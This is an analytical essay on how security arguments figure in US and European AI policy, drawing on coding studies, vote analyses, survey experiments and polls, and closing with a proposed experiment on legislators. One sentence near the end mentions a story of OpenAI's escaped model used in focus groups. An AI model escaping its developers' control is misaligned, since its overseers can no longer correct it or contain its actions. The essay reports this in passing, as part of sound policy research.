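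The timing looked suspicious because Vice President JD Vance had attacked European regulation at the Paris summit that week. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, denied giving in to American pressure and said the aim was to make Europe more competitive. The directive was in trouble before Vance spoke, because several governments and most of the industry thought it unnecessary now that the EU had revised its product liability rules to cover software. Those rules, which member states had to adopt by 9 December 2026, make producers pay for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. They generally do not cover someone whom an algorithm unfairly refused a job, which is where the withdrawn directive would have helped most.

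Competitiveness explains the liability decision and much of the omnibus better than security does, though European politicians often treat the two as connected. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which shaped the Commission's programme, describes dependence on foreign technology as a danger to Europe's security, so a minister could have supported simpler AI rules for partly strategic reasons. But that argument appears in neither the omnibus nor the withdrawal notice, and both proposals drew their strongest support from companies worried about costs.

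The omnibus did not change Article 2(3) or postpone the duties for systemic-risk models, which had applied since August 2025. So by the end of 2026 the European rules on weapons, hacking and loss of control were in force, while most of those against biased software had not yet taken effect. The United States reached a similar position in 2025, when it kept voluntary tests for weapons risks and ended tests for discrimination. In Europe, though, the cause was administrative, because the Code of Practice was ready before the standards for high-risk systems.

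### The Council of Europe convention

The exemption in the AI Act also affected the framework convention on AI, a treaty that the Council of Europe adopted in May 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the EU. Countries that join the convention promise to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

An early draft of the convention would have covered national security. In 2022 the Czech Republic, then chairing the EU Council's meetings, set out options for the EU's position. One was to exclude national security from the convention on the grounds that the AI Act excluded it, according to Biometric Update's *EU Parliament meeting shows facial recognition still at the center*. The act was not yet law, and Parliament had not adopted its position on it, so governments were using a clause they were still negotiating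 to justify a similar one in an international treaty.

The final convention lets a country exempt activities that protect its national security interests, as long as those activities respect international law, including human rights law, and the country's democratic institutions. It excludes national defence altogether. Parties other than the EU also wanted these exemptions. The United States, Canada, Israel and Japan took part in the negotiations as non-members of the organisation, and the United States in particular did not want a European treaty to limit its intelligence agencies. The United States, Britain and the EU all signed in September 2024.

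Vogiatzoglou finds this exemption particularly hard to justify because the Council of Europe's own European Convention on Human Rights does not exclude national security. That convention binds every EU member state and Britain. If an intelligence service's software wrongly marks someone as a terrorist, that person may get no help from the AI Act or the new treaty, but can still take the government to the European Court of Human Rights.

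## What studies of texts and votes show

The bills and orders described so far may not be typical. To look beyond single cases, researchers have coded policy documents, scored bills by computer, and modelled tweets and votes. This work can show how common the security argument is and which ideas appear alongside it. It can't show that the argument caused a clause to pass, because nobody can observe the same bill with different wording. Only one of the six studies here includes data on votes.

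### Counting frames in official texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tagged passages in their 25 American texts with 30 codes, such as "risk" and "adversary". They took most of the codes from securitization theory and added others after a first reading. Then they counted how often each code appeared and how often pairs of codes appeared together.

"Security" was the commonest code, with 1,367 uses. The table shows how often four other codes accompanied the language of risk, threats and adversaries.

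| Accompanying code | With "risk" (1,135 uses) | With "threat" (383 uses) | With "adversary" (255 uses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 145 | 90 | 25 |
| Control | 106 | 14 | 13 |
| Regulation | 66 | 7 | 1 |
| Militarization | 27 | 11 | 18 |

The codes "regulation" and "adversary" appeared together only once in the whole collection. Even after allowing for how common each code is, regulation came up least often alongside adversaries. It appeared in roughly 6 percent of the passages about risk, 2 percent of those about threats and less than 1 percent of those about adversaries. Critics who think the security argument displaces regulation could cite this, but defence bodies write much of the material about adversaries, and regulating companies isn't their job.

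The clearest contrast is between two official documents. In President Biden's 2023 executive order, "regulation" made up 20 percent of all codings and "militarization" 2 percent. In the NSCAI's report, which referred to China 696 times, regulation made up 3 percent and militarization 11 percent. So the same government used both threat logic and risk logic. Two of the 25 texts used neither, one of them a speech by Secretary of State Antony Blinken on AI and development.

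Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that an institution's mandate explains whether it uses threat logic or risk logic. They also consider whether the party in power matters, since most of the threat texts date from Trump's first term and most of the risk texts from Biden's. They call the evidence for a party effect inconclusive, partly because Trump's 2020 order on AI in federal agencies is closer to risk logic.

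Their reading of Biden's order as mainly risk logic relies largely on the code "risk", which made up 42 percent of the order's codings. This describes the wording fairly, but the order's reporting duty for developers was based on the Defense Production Act. Counting codes gives a passage about that duty the same weight as one that merely encourages an agency to issue guidance, so it understates how much the order depended on a security power.

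The sample is a bigger problem. The researchers searched government websites for documents that discussed AI together with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so they were bound to find a lot of security language. They included texts that didn't fit their expectations, which helps, but they don't list all 25 or report whether a second person would have coded them the same way. Long documents can also dominate the totals. The counts are good evidence of which ideas appear together, but they can't show what share of American AI policy uses threat logic.

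A second study gives a very different impression of American policy. Guo and Zhang took official texts from the EU, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025 and measured which terms appear near each other. Their program moved a window of 15 terms through each collection and calculated a score for each pair:

score(x, y) = log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ] ÷ −log P(x, y)

P(x) is the share of windows that contain a term, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both. A score of 0 means two terms appear together no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they always appear together.

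In the European texts, the closest neighbours of "safety" were "health" (0.52) and "security" (0.32). In the American texts they were "robustness" (0.38) and "reliability" (0.34). In the Chinese texts, the word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was closest to "stability" (0.24). Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same word for different things, with Europe referring to a product that needs a certificate, the United States to an engineering system that has to work, and China to social order.

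The European result is solid, since "health" and "safety" shared 715 windows and the AI Act often names the two together. The American result is much weaker. The researchers report that "robustness" fell into 15 windows, and a single mention of a term falls into 15 overlapping windows, so "robustness" and "reliability" probably appeared once each in the entire American collection. "Safety" appeared only 26 times, compared with 154 in the European texts.

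Among the American terms with the most connections were "right", "privacy" and "automated system". "Discrimination" appeared 49 times, but "adversary", "threat" and "national security" are not among the 49 leading terms. This study therefore found an emphasis on privacy and civil rights in American policy, while the other found an emphasis on adversaries, although both included Biden's order. The choice of documents probably explains most of the difference. Neither study was designed to sample the bills before Congress.

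### Scoring bills by category

A team led by Paulo Carvão at Harvard did include bills. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* scores each text on national security, safety and security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. After interviewing 24 experts, the team settled on a weighted checklist for each category, with 31 items in all.

To score a policy, a program cuts the text into overlapping passages of 200 words. A language model then converts each passage, and the definition of each checklist item, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program compares these lists and, for each item, keeps the score of the passage that matches it best. It then multiplies each item's score by its weight and adds up the results. The team built the method on 91 policies and tested it on a larger set of 883.

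The AI subtitle of the fiscal 2026 defence act shows how the national security score comes about.

| Checklist item | Weight | Best match | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence and military applications | 20% | 63.71 | 12.74 |
| Protection of critical infrastructure | 20% | 57.68 | 11.54 |
| Export controls and technological sovereignty | 15% | 55.59 | 8.34 |
| Foreign influence and espionage | 15% | 58.50 | 8.78 |
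| Cyber defence | 15% | 64.54 | 9.68 |
| Coordination between agencies and allies | 15% | 60.93 | 9.14 |
| National security score | 100% | | 60.21 (before rounding) |

The same text scored 56.40 on industrial policy, 52.69 on safety, 49.84 on rights and 49.29 on antitrust. Its provisions have little to do with monopolies, so a score in the high forties may mean almost nothing. Most item scores in the study fall between 40 and 65, so a ten-point gap is large.

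Safety and national security overlap heavily. The 20 documents that the researchers chose as models of safety policy scored, on average, about 55 on national security and 53 on safety. The researchers argue that the overlap is real because cybersecurity belongs to both subjects, which is reasonable for measures such as securing model weights.

Eight of the 20 safety documents scored higher on national security than on anything else, and all eight came from the executive branch. They were a Biden order on cybersecurity and seven items from Trump's AI Action Plan, including those on biosecurity and incident response. None of the bills or state laws scored highest on national security. This matches the American record, in which presidents relied on security powers while California and New York mostly did not. But many of the gaps between scores are only a few points.

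Some of the results are hard to believe. Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination scored 56.69 on national security, slightly above the AI Diffusion Rule on exports, at 56.56. The method responds to related vocabulary, and both texts discuss AI systems, risks and compliance. Keeping only the best match probably also favours long documents, which have more passages to choose from. California's SB 53 appears twice in the results, with safety scores of 55.28 and 43.87, possibly because the team scored different parts of the law.

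The researchers also gave the checklists to six commercial AI models, which scored the Colorado law between 0 and 9 on national security. The researchers think commercial models concentrate on a text's main subject and miss its secondary themes, but for the Colorado law, the commercial models' scores seem closer to the truth. Their scores for the defence subtitle varied much more, from 39 to 71.

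The team warns that its scores measure whether a topic is present, not whether a provision has legal force. Framing is also hard to study from these scores because sponsors make their case mainly in speeches, press releases and titles, and a statute's operative text seldom repeats it. The FRONTIER Act would probably score well on national security because it covers weapons and cyberattacks, although its sponsors did not lead with that argument. Researchers who want to measure framing therefore have to study what legislators say and hear.

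### Where legislators' arguments come from

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that Richard Blumenthal's Senate judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach reviewed 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses and grouped their statements into themes.

Most of the witnesses had ties to the technology industry. Eight came directly from technology companies, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and five more had past or present ties to the industry. The rest were four academics, three representatives of media companies and one state election official. (Leach's text elsewhere counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, which doesn't match this list.) No witness represented the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, though Helen Toner came from a Georgetown University research centre on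 security and technology. Security arguments in these hearings therefore came largely from executives and senators.

Leach found that witnesses and senators shared three assumptions. They believed that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies' success serves the country's values and its position against rivals. Leach calls the third assumption "AI nationalism". William Dally of Nvidia wanted to weigh national security against "preserving the U.S. lead". Rijul Gupta, who ran the company Deep Media, warned senators not to copy China's state-driven approach. Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party. In Leach's view, such talk made strict regulation look un-American.

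The evidence for that last step is thin. Leach supports each theme with selected quotations but doesn't count how often it came up or compare these hearings with others. The subcommittee's leaders, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, also produced one of the strictest proposals of the period, their 2023 licensing framework, so the shared assumptions evidently didn't keep strong rules from being considered. They may better explain why a pause in development was never considered, since Blumenthal told the second hearing that he didn't think one would happen.

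Legislators might also take their arguments from the public. The political scientist Daniel Schiff tested this in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024) with three collections from 2017 to 2019: 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles. He used keyword lists to label each item as about economic innovation, ethics or geopolitical competition, and an item could have more than one label.

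Attention to two subjects can rise together simply because both are becoming more popular. Schiff therefore used ARIMA models, which account for a series' trend and for how much each week's value depends on earlier weeks. He then estimated how many more tweets members of Congress sent in weeks when public tweeting rose by one standard deviation, a typical swing.

| Subject of the tweets | Tweets by members of Congress | Increase in Congress when public tweeting rises | p-value |
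|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 1,477 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Economic innovation | 417 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 413 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Geopolitical competition | 187 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

Public discussion seemed to lead Congress's attention to AI in general and to its economic side, but Schiff found no sign of this for competition with rival states. Schiff checked the results with a second technique, vector autoregression, which allows for the public, Congress and the newspaper all influencing one another over the following two weeks. In this analysis, public tweets accounted for 9 to 10 percent of the variation in Congress's overall attention to AI.

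Competition's share of AI tweets by members of Congress rose from almost nothing in 2017 to about a quarter in 2019. If members weren't following the public, they may have been following military and geopolitical experts, as Schiff suggests. The timing fits, because Congress created the NSCAI in 2018. But Schiff did not measure what experts told legislators. A typical week also had less than one congressional tweet about competition, so the models could easily have missed a modest influence.

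His figures also count against a simple version of the claim that security talk crowds out other concerns. Over the same period, ethics grew faster than competition as a topic, from close to zero to about half of members' AI tweets. Members were talking about bias and fairness more than ever while Congress passed no law against biased private software. However, a member can tweet about fairness without giving up anything else.

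Schiff is cautious about claiming causation, because an outside event, such as a scandal over facial recognition, could prompt the public and Congress to tweet in the same week. People who use the hashtag #AI are not a representative sample of the public, and his competition label covers economic rivalry with China as well as military danger. His data end more than six years before Mythos, so the patterns may have changed.

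### How state legislators voted

Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, studied how state legislators voted on AI bills. Starting from a database of bills from 2018 to 2022, they found 32 votes on final passage, in which legislators cast more than 1,700 individual votes. They sorted the bills into those that protect consumers, for example from biased insurance decisions, and the rest, which mostly promote economic development.

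Democrats and liberals were more likely to support the consumer protection bills, but support for the development bills had no clear partisan pattern. Measured by how far each party voted as a bloc, AI votes were less partisan than other votes at first but slightly more partisan by 2022. States under Democratic control were more likely to adopt AI laws, and states with rising unemployment or inflation were less likely to.

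These results offer a rival explanation for why protections against discrimination later struggled in Washington. The parties were already dividing over consumer protection in the states by 2022, before frontier models and rivalry with China dominated the debate. A Republican Congress might therefore have ignored a bill on biased hiring software even if nobody had called AI a security issue. The evidence is modest, because it covers only 32 votes and the researchers did not separate discrimination from other consumer issues.

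The study also had no category for security, so it can't show whether legislators vote differently on a bill when its sponsors invoke an adversary. Even with that category, votes on final passage would leave out every bill that died in committee, where most federal AI proposals have ended. Those votes can't show whether a security argument helped a bill get a hearing or gave a chairman a reason to refuse one.

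Tracing copied text would help with part of this problem. Carvão's team describes how researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University did this across 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions. The same method could follow a clause from a commission's draft into bills that passed and bills that failed. But sponsors choose their arguments to suit the bill and the committee, so a clause with a security rationale might do better only because its sponsors chose an easier bill or committee. Researchers can rule that out by randomly assigning the argument each legislator receives, as Schiff and a co-author did in a field experiment.

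## What experiments and surveys show

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff (2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each office received one of six versions of the email, chosen at random.

The emails combined three kinds of content with two frames for AI, one stressing technological competition and the other ethics. Some offices received a story, some received neutral facts with a fact sheet, and a control group received only background on the think tank. One story was about growing US-China competition. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after facial recognition misidentified him. The emails also invited offices to a webinar that December. The researchers measured engagement by whether anyone clicked the links, registered for the webinar or attended it.

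Offices that received expert information engaged 28 percent more than the control group, and offices that received a story engaged 34 percent more. These increases are relative, so if 10 in every 100 control offices had engaged, about 13 in 100 would have engaged with a story. Schiff and Schiff found that the ethical frame worked as well as the competition frame with both parties. Offices in better-resourced legislatures engaged more, as did offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI.

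State legislators did not need to hear about China to pay attention to AI. The experiment can't show whether security talk crowds out concern about rights, because no office received both messages.

Clicking a link also shows much less commitment than sponsoring a bill. A click takes a few seconds and may come from an aide, or from someone looking for material to argue against. A legislator who sponsors a bill takes a public position and may annoy companies or party leaders. Clicks are a reasonable measure of attention, and other researchers use them that way. The Danish experiment *Which information do politicians pay attention to?* tracked whether election candidates opened a report on climate change or schools. But most AI bills fail after legislators have already noticed the subject.

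Schiff and Schiff also did not isolate a security argument. Their competition frame mixed economics with geopolitics, so a legislator might have opened the China story out of concern for local employers. The two stories were about different subjects, whereas a clean test would give different reasons for the same rule. And in 2021 nobody could cite a model like Mythos as a reason for urgency.

### Officials, aides and security professionals

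Most local US officials surveyed in 2022, and again in 2023 after ChatGPT's release, supported government oversight of AI. They favoured specific rules on data privacy and unemployment caused by AI, among other subjects. They expected more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, and many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. All of these dangers can arise without a foreign enemy, but local officials have little to do with defence and might be expected to think of domestic harms first.

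The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports on a poll in which 57 percent of aides wanted a "reasonable combination" of federal and state AI rules rather than a single federal mandate. The institute opposes federal preemption of state AI laws, so it had an interest in the result. Still, companies and the White House had argued for one national regime partly on security grounds, and the poll suggests they had not convinced most of the people who draft the laws.

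Not everyone with a career in national security favours speed in AI development, and some want more caution. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that a majority of the security professionals surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. The institute's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) reports that 47 percent of them had worked for the Pentagon and 17 percent for Congress. The institute collected their answers between 30 April and 15 July 2026, soon after the Mythos announcement and during the dispute over Fable 5, with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules. A survey of this kind can't show what changed anyone's mind.

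### Public preferences at work, in policing and in war

In a conjoint experiment, people see pairs of invented proposals and choose the one they prefer from each pair. The features of each proposal, such as who enforces it, vary at random. Researchers calculate how often people chose proposals with a given feature, averaged over all the other features. This shows how much each feature matters without asking people to explain their choices.

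*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a survey experiment run in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants judged pairs of proposals for governing AI. Each proposal aimed to protect people's safety or to promote innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. Everyone judged three pairs about the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare, in random order. Before each set, they read a short, balanced account of the benefits and risks.

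People chose safety proposals about 56 percent of the time and innovation proposals about 44 percent, a gap of 12 percentage points. This gap understates the preference, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43 percent of pairs. When only one proposal aimed at safety, people chose it about 60 percent of the time. The gaps on the other two features were about a quarter as large.

| Setting | Safety or innovation | Governments or technology firms | International or national rules |
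|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace | Safety | No clear preference | International, modestly |
| Policing | Safety | Governments | International, modestly |
| Warfare | Safety | Governments | International, more strongly |

The preference for safety was about equally strong for workplaces, policing and warfare. It should have been weaker for warfare if military competition made people willing to accept more danger in return for better technology. The security setting did affect who people wanted in charge. They trusted firms about as much as governments to write workplace rules, but not rules for police or armies, and they favored international rules more strongly for war than for the other settings. Americans as a whole had no clear preference between national and international rules, and the Chinese preferred national ones.

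This evidence shows how people responded to subjects rather than to arguments. The introduction to the warfare questions mentioned both battlefield advantage and the loss of human control, so nobody read a one-sided case about an enemy. The respondents were also members of the public. Those with high education, high incomes and professional jobs, a group that includes most legislators, favoured safety less strongly than others did.

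An earlier conjoint experiment compared security and rights more directly. For *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv surveyed 45,135 people in six countries in the summer of 2024 about possible international agreements. They randomly varied whether an agreement covered autonomous weapons, discrimination, user data, job losses, misinformation or AI risks in general. Agreements on user data got the most support, but when asked directly what worried them, respondents most often named weapons and job losses. The researchers are unsure why, and suggest that people may think rules work better for privacy. If so, people who fear a use of AI won't necessarily support a rule about it.

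### Voters and the race with China

Large majorities of Americans support AI rules in polls, whether or not the question mentions a security threat. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026), a survey of 750 Republican voters, 81 percent said the government should be able to delay a model if national security experts found a serious cyber or biological threat. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 84 percent of Republicans favoured a government test for AI that makes important decisions about people, covering bias and illegality as well as security flaws. The questions differ too much to compare the two figures directly, but the results suggest that sponsors didn't need a security argument to win over Republican voters.

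In the second poll, university researchers first showed all 1,202 respondents arguments on both sides. Between 59 and 69 percent found the arguments against testing convincing, including the claim that caution would hurt innovation, but 77 to 84 percent found the arguments for it convincing. A more direct security argument also did not turn most respondents against a treaty on autonomous weapons. Most agreed that the treaty could give enemies the upper hand, or found similar objections convincing, but 74 percent still wanted it.

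Polls that mention the race with China get different answers depending on the alternative they offer. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, April 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even at the possible cost of America's lead. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, instead asked people twice whether they wanted AI developed as quickly as possible. The share who did rose to 33 percent, still a minority, after they had considered China becoming the world leader. The pollster calls this a 14 percent increase, but the poll had no control group, so some of the rise may come from asking the question again.

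Fear of China also seems to go with support for AI oversight. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 American adults in the spring of 2025 who should run the most capable AI systems. Each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership, on a ten-point scale, went with roughly 14 percent higher odds of choosing the US government and 11 percent higher odds of choosing private firms. The odds of saying that no oversight was necessary did not change with concern about China. These are only correlations, and the most popular answer was "none of the above", but they are some evidence against the idea that worry about China makes voters hostile to regulation. Gallup, in research with the Special Competitive Studies Project, the private successor to the NSCAI, also found that Americans want both national progress in AI and safety rules.

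Voters support liability for security harms and personal harms about equally. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies. Seventy percent wanted companies held liable if AI gave instructions to a terrorist, and the same share wanted them held liable if it persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide. Congress has passed neither rule, but probably not because voters care about only one of these dangers.

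### The comparison nobody has made

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned legislators, aides or voters to read either a security argument or a rights or safety argument for the same AI rule. The nearest precedent is GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a January 2019 report, in which American adults read one of three short articles or none. A nationalist article, quoting a security official, called for heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The other two warned that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war, one quoting Elon Musk and the other Stephen Hawking.

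Only the Musk article had a clear effect, reducing agreement that the country should invest more in military AI by 27 percent. The nationalist article changed little. But everyone, including the control group, had first read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The control group had already seen a security frame, so the nationalist article could add less.

A later experiment on autonomous weapons comes closer to separating the effect of an enemy threat from the effect of information about risk. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, researchers in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China varied the information about targeting risks and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about risk affected support, but the enemy's identity had no significant effect. Every version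 included an enemy, so the experiment could not test whether mentioning one affects support.

Experiments that varied the argument for regulation have mostly left out security. Abendroth-Dias, in *Who, why, and when to regulate AI?*, randomly assigned 1,310 people in the EU and the United States, including policymakers and their advisers, to read about different risks (disinformation, job losses and online child safety). Arguments about disinformation and child safety persuaded conservatives more than liberals, who already supported regulation more. Gallego and Kuo's *Preferences over AI Regulation*, a 2024 study of six countries, did include security among several subjects. In most areas, arguments about the cost of regulation lowered support more than any other kind of argument, which helps explain why opponents of AI rules keep citing lost innovation.

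Campaigners have also tested messages, though less rigorously. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people turned a dial to show how they felt as they listened. In July, warnings from AI executives failed to convince conservatives that catastrophic risks were real. In August, the researchers replaced the warnings with the story of OpenAI's escaped model and Hugging Face, which worked much better. Conservatives worried more than liberals about China getting advanced chips, but the story that persuaded them involved no foreign enemy. The groups were small, and the researchers also changed other parts of the script in August.

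A direct test would keep the bill the same and change only the reason for it. Incident reporting would suit the purpose. A real advocacy group would send each state legislator an identical bill and summary, with one of four openings chosen at random:

- Hostile states and terrorists could exploit flaws in AI systems, and the government needs to know about them.
- AI systems fail in ways their developers don't foresee, and other developers need to learn from those failures.
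- Faulty systems have harmed ordinary people, who deserve to know what happened.
- No argument, only a description of the bill.

The researchers would then record who cosponsored the bill and who asked for changes. Adam Zelizer has shown that such an experiment is practical. He briefed about 75 members of a Southern state legislature, each on four bills picked at random from 16 (*Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, Niskanen Center). In *Legislating while Learning* (2018), he used the random choice to measure how information affects legislators' positions.

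To test crowding out, the draft bill would also contain two optional clauses, one covering incidents in which AI helps someone build weapons and one covering incidents of discrimination. Each office would say which clauses it wanted to keep. If offices that read the security argument dropped the discrimination clause more often than offices that did not, the argument would have narrowed the bill.

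The experiment would have to be large. If a good argument raised cosponsorship from 5 percent of legislators with no argument to 7 percent, researchers would need about 2,200 legislators for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Four versions would take more legislators than all the states have, so researchers would have to drop one or settle for detecting only larger effects. In Congress, with 535 members split between two arguments and 10 percent support for the weaker one, the stronger would need about 18 percent support for researchers to detect the difference reliably.

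State legislators are also not responsible for national defence, so a security argument might work better in Congress than in a state capital. Researchers could add a conjoint experiment with congressional aides, varying the sponsor's argument along with the bill's contents. They would need to analyse each party separately, because a security argument may work on only one. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff are already studying what turns AI into a partisan issue in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026). Neither design could show why a committee chairman schedules a markup, because there are too few chairmen to divide into groups.
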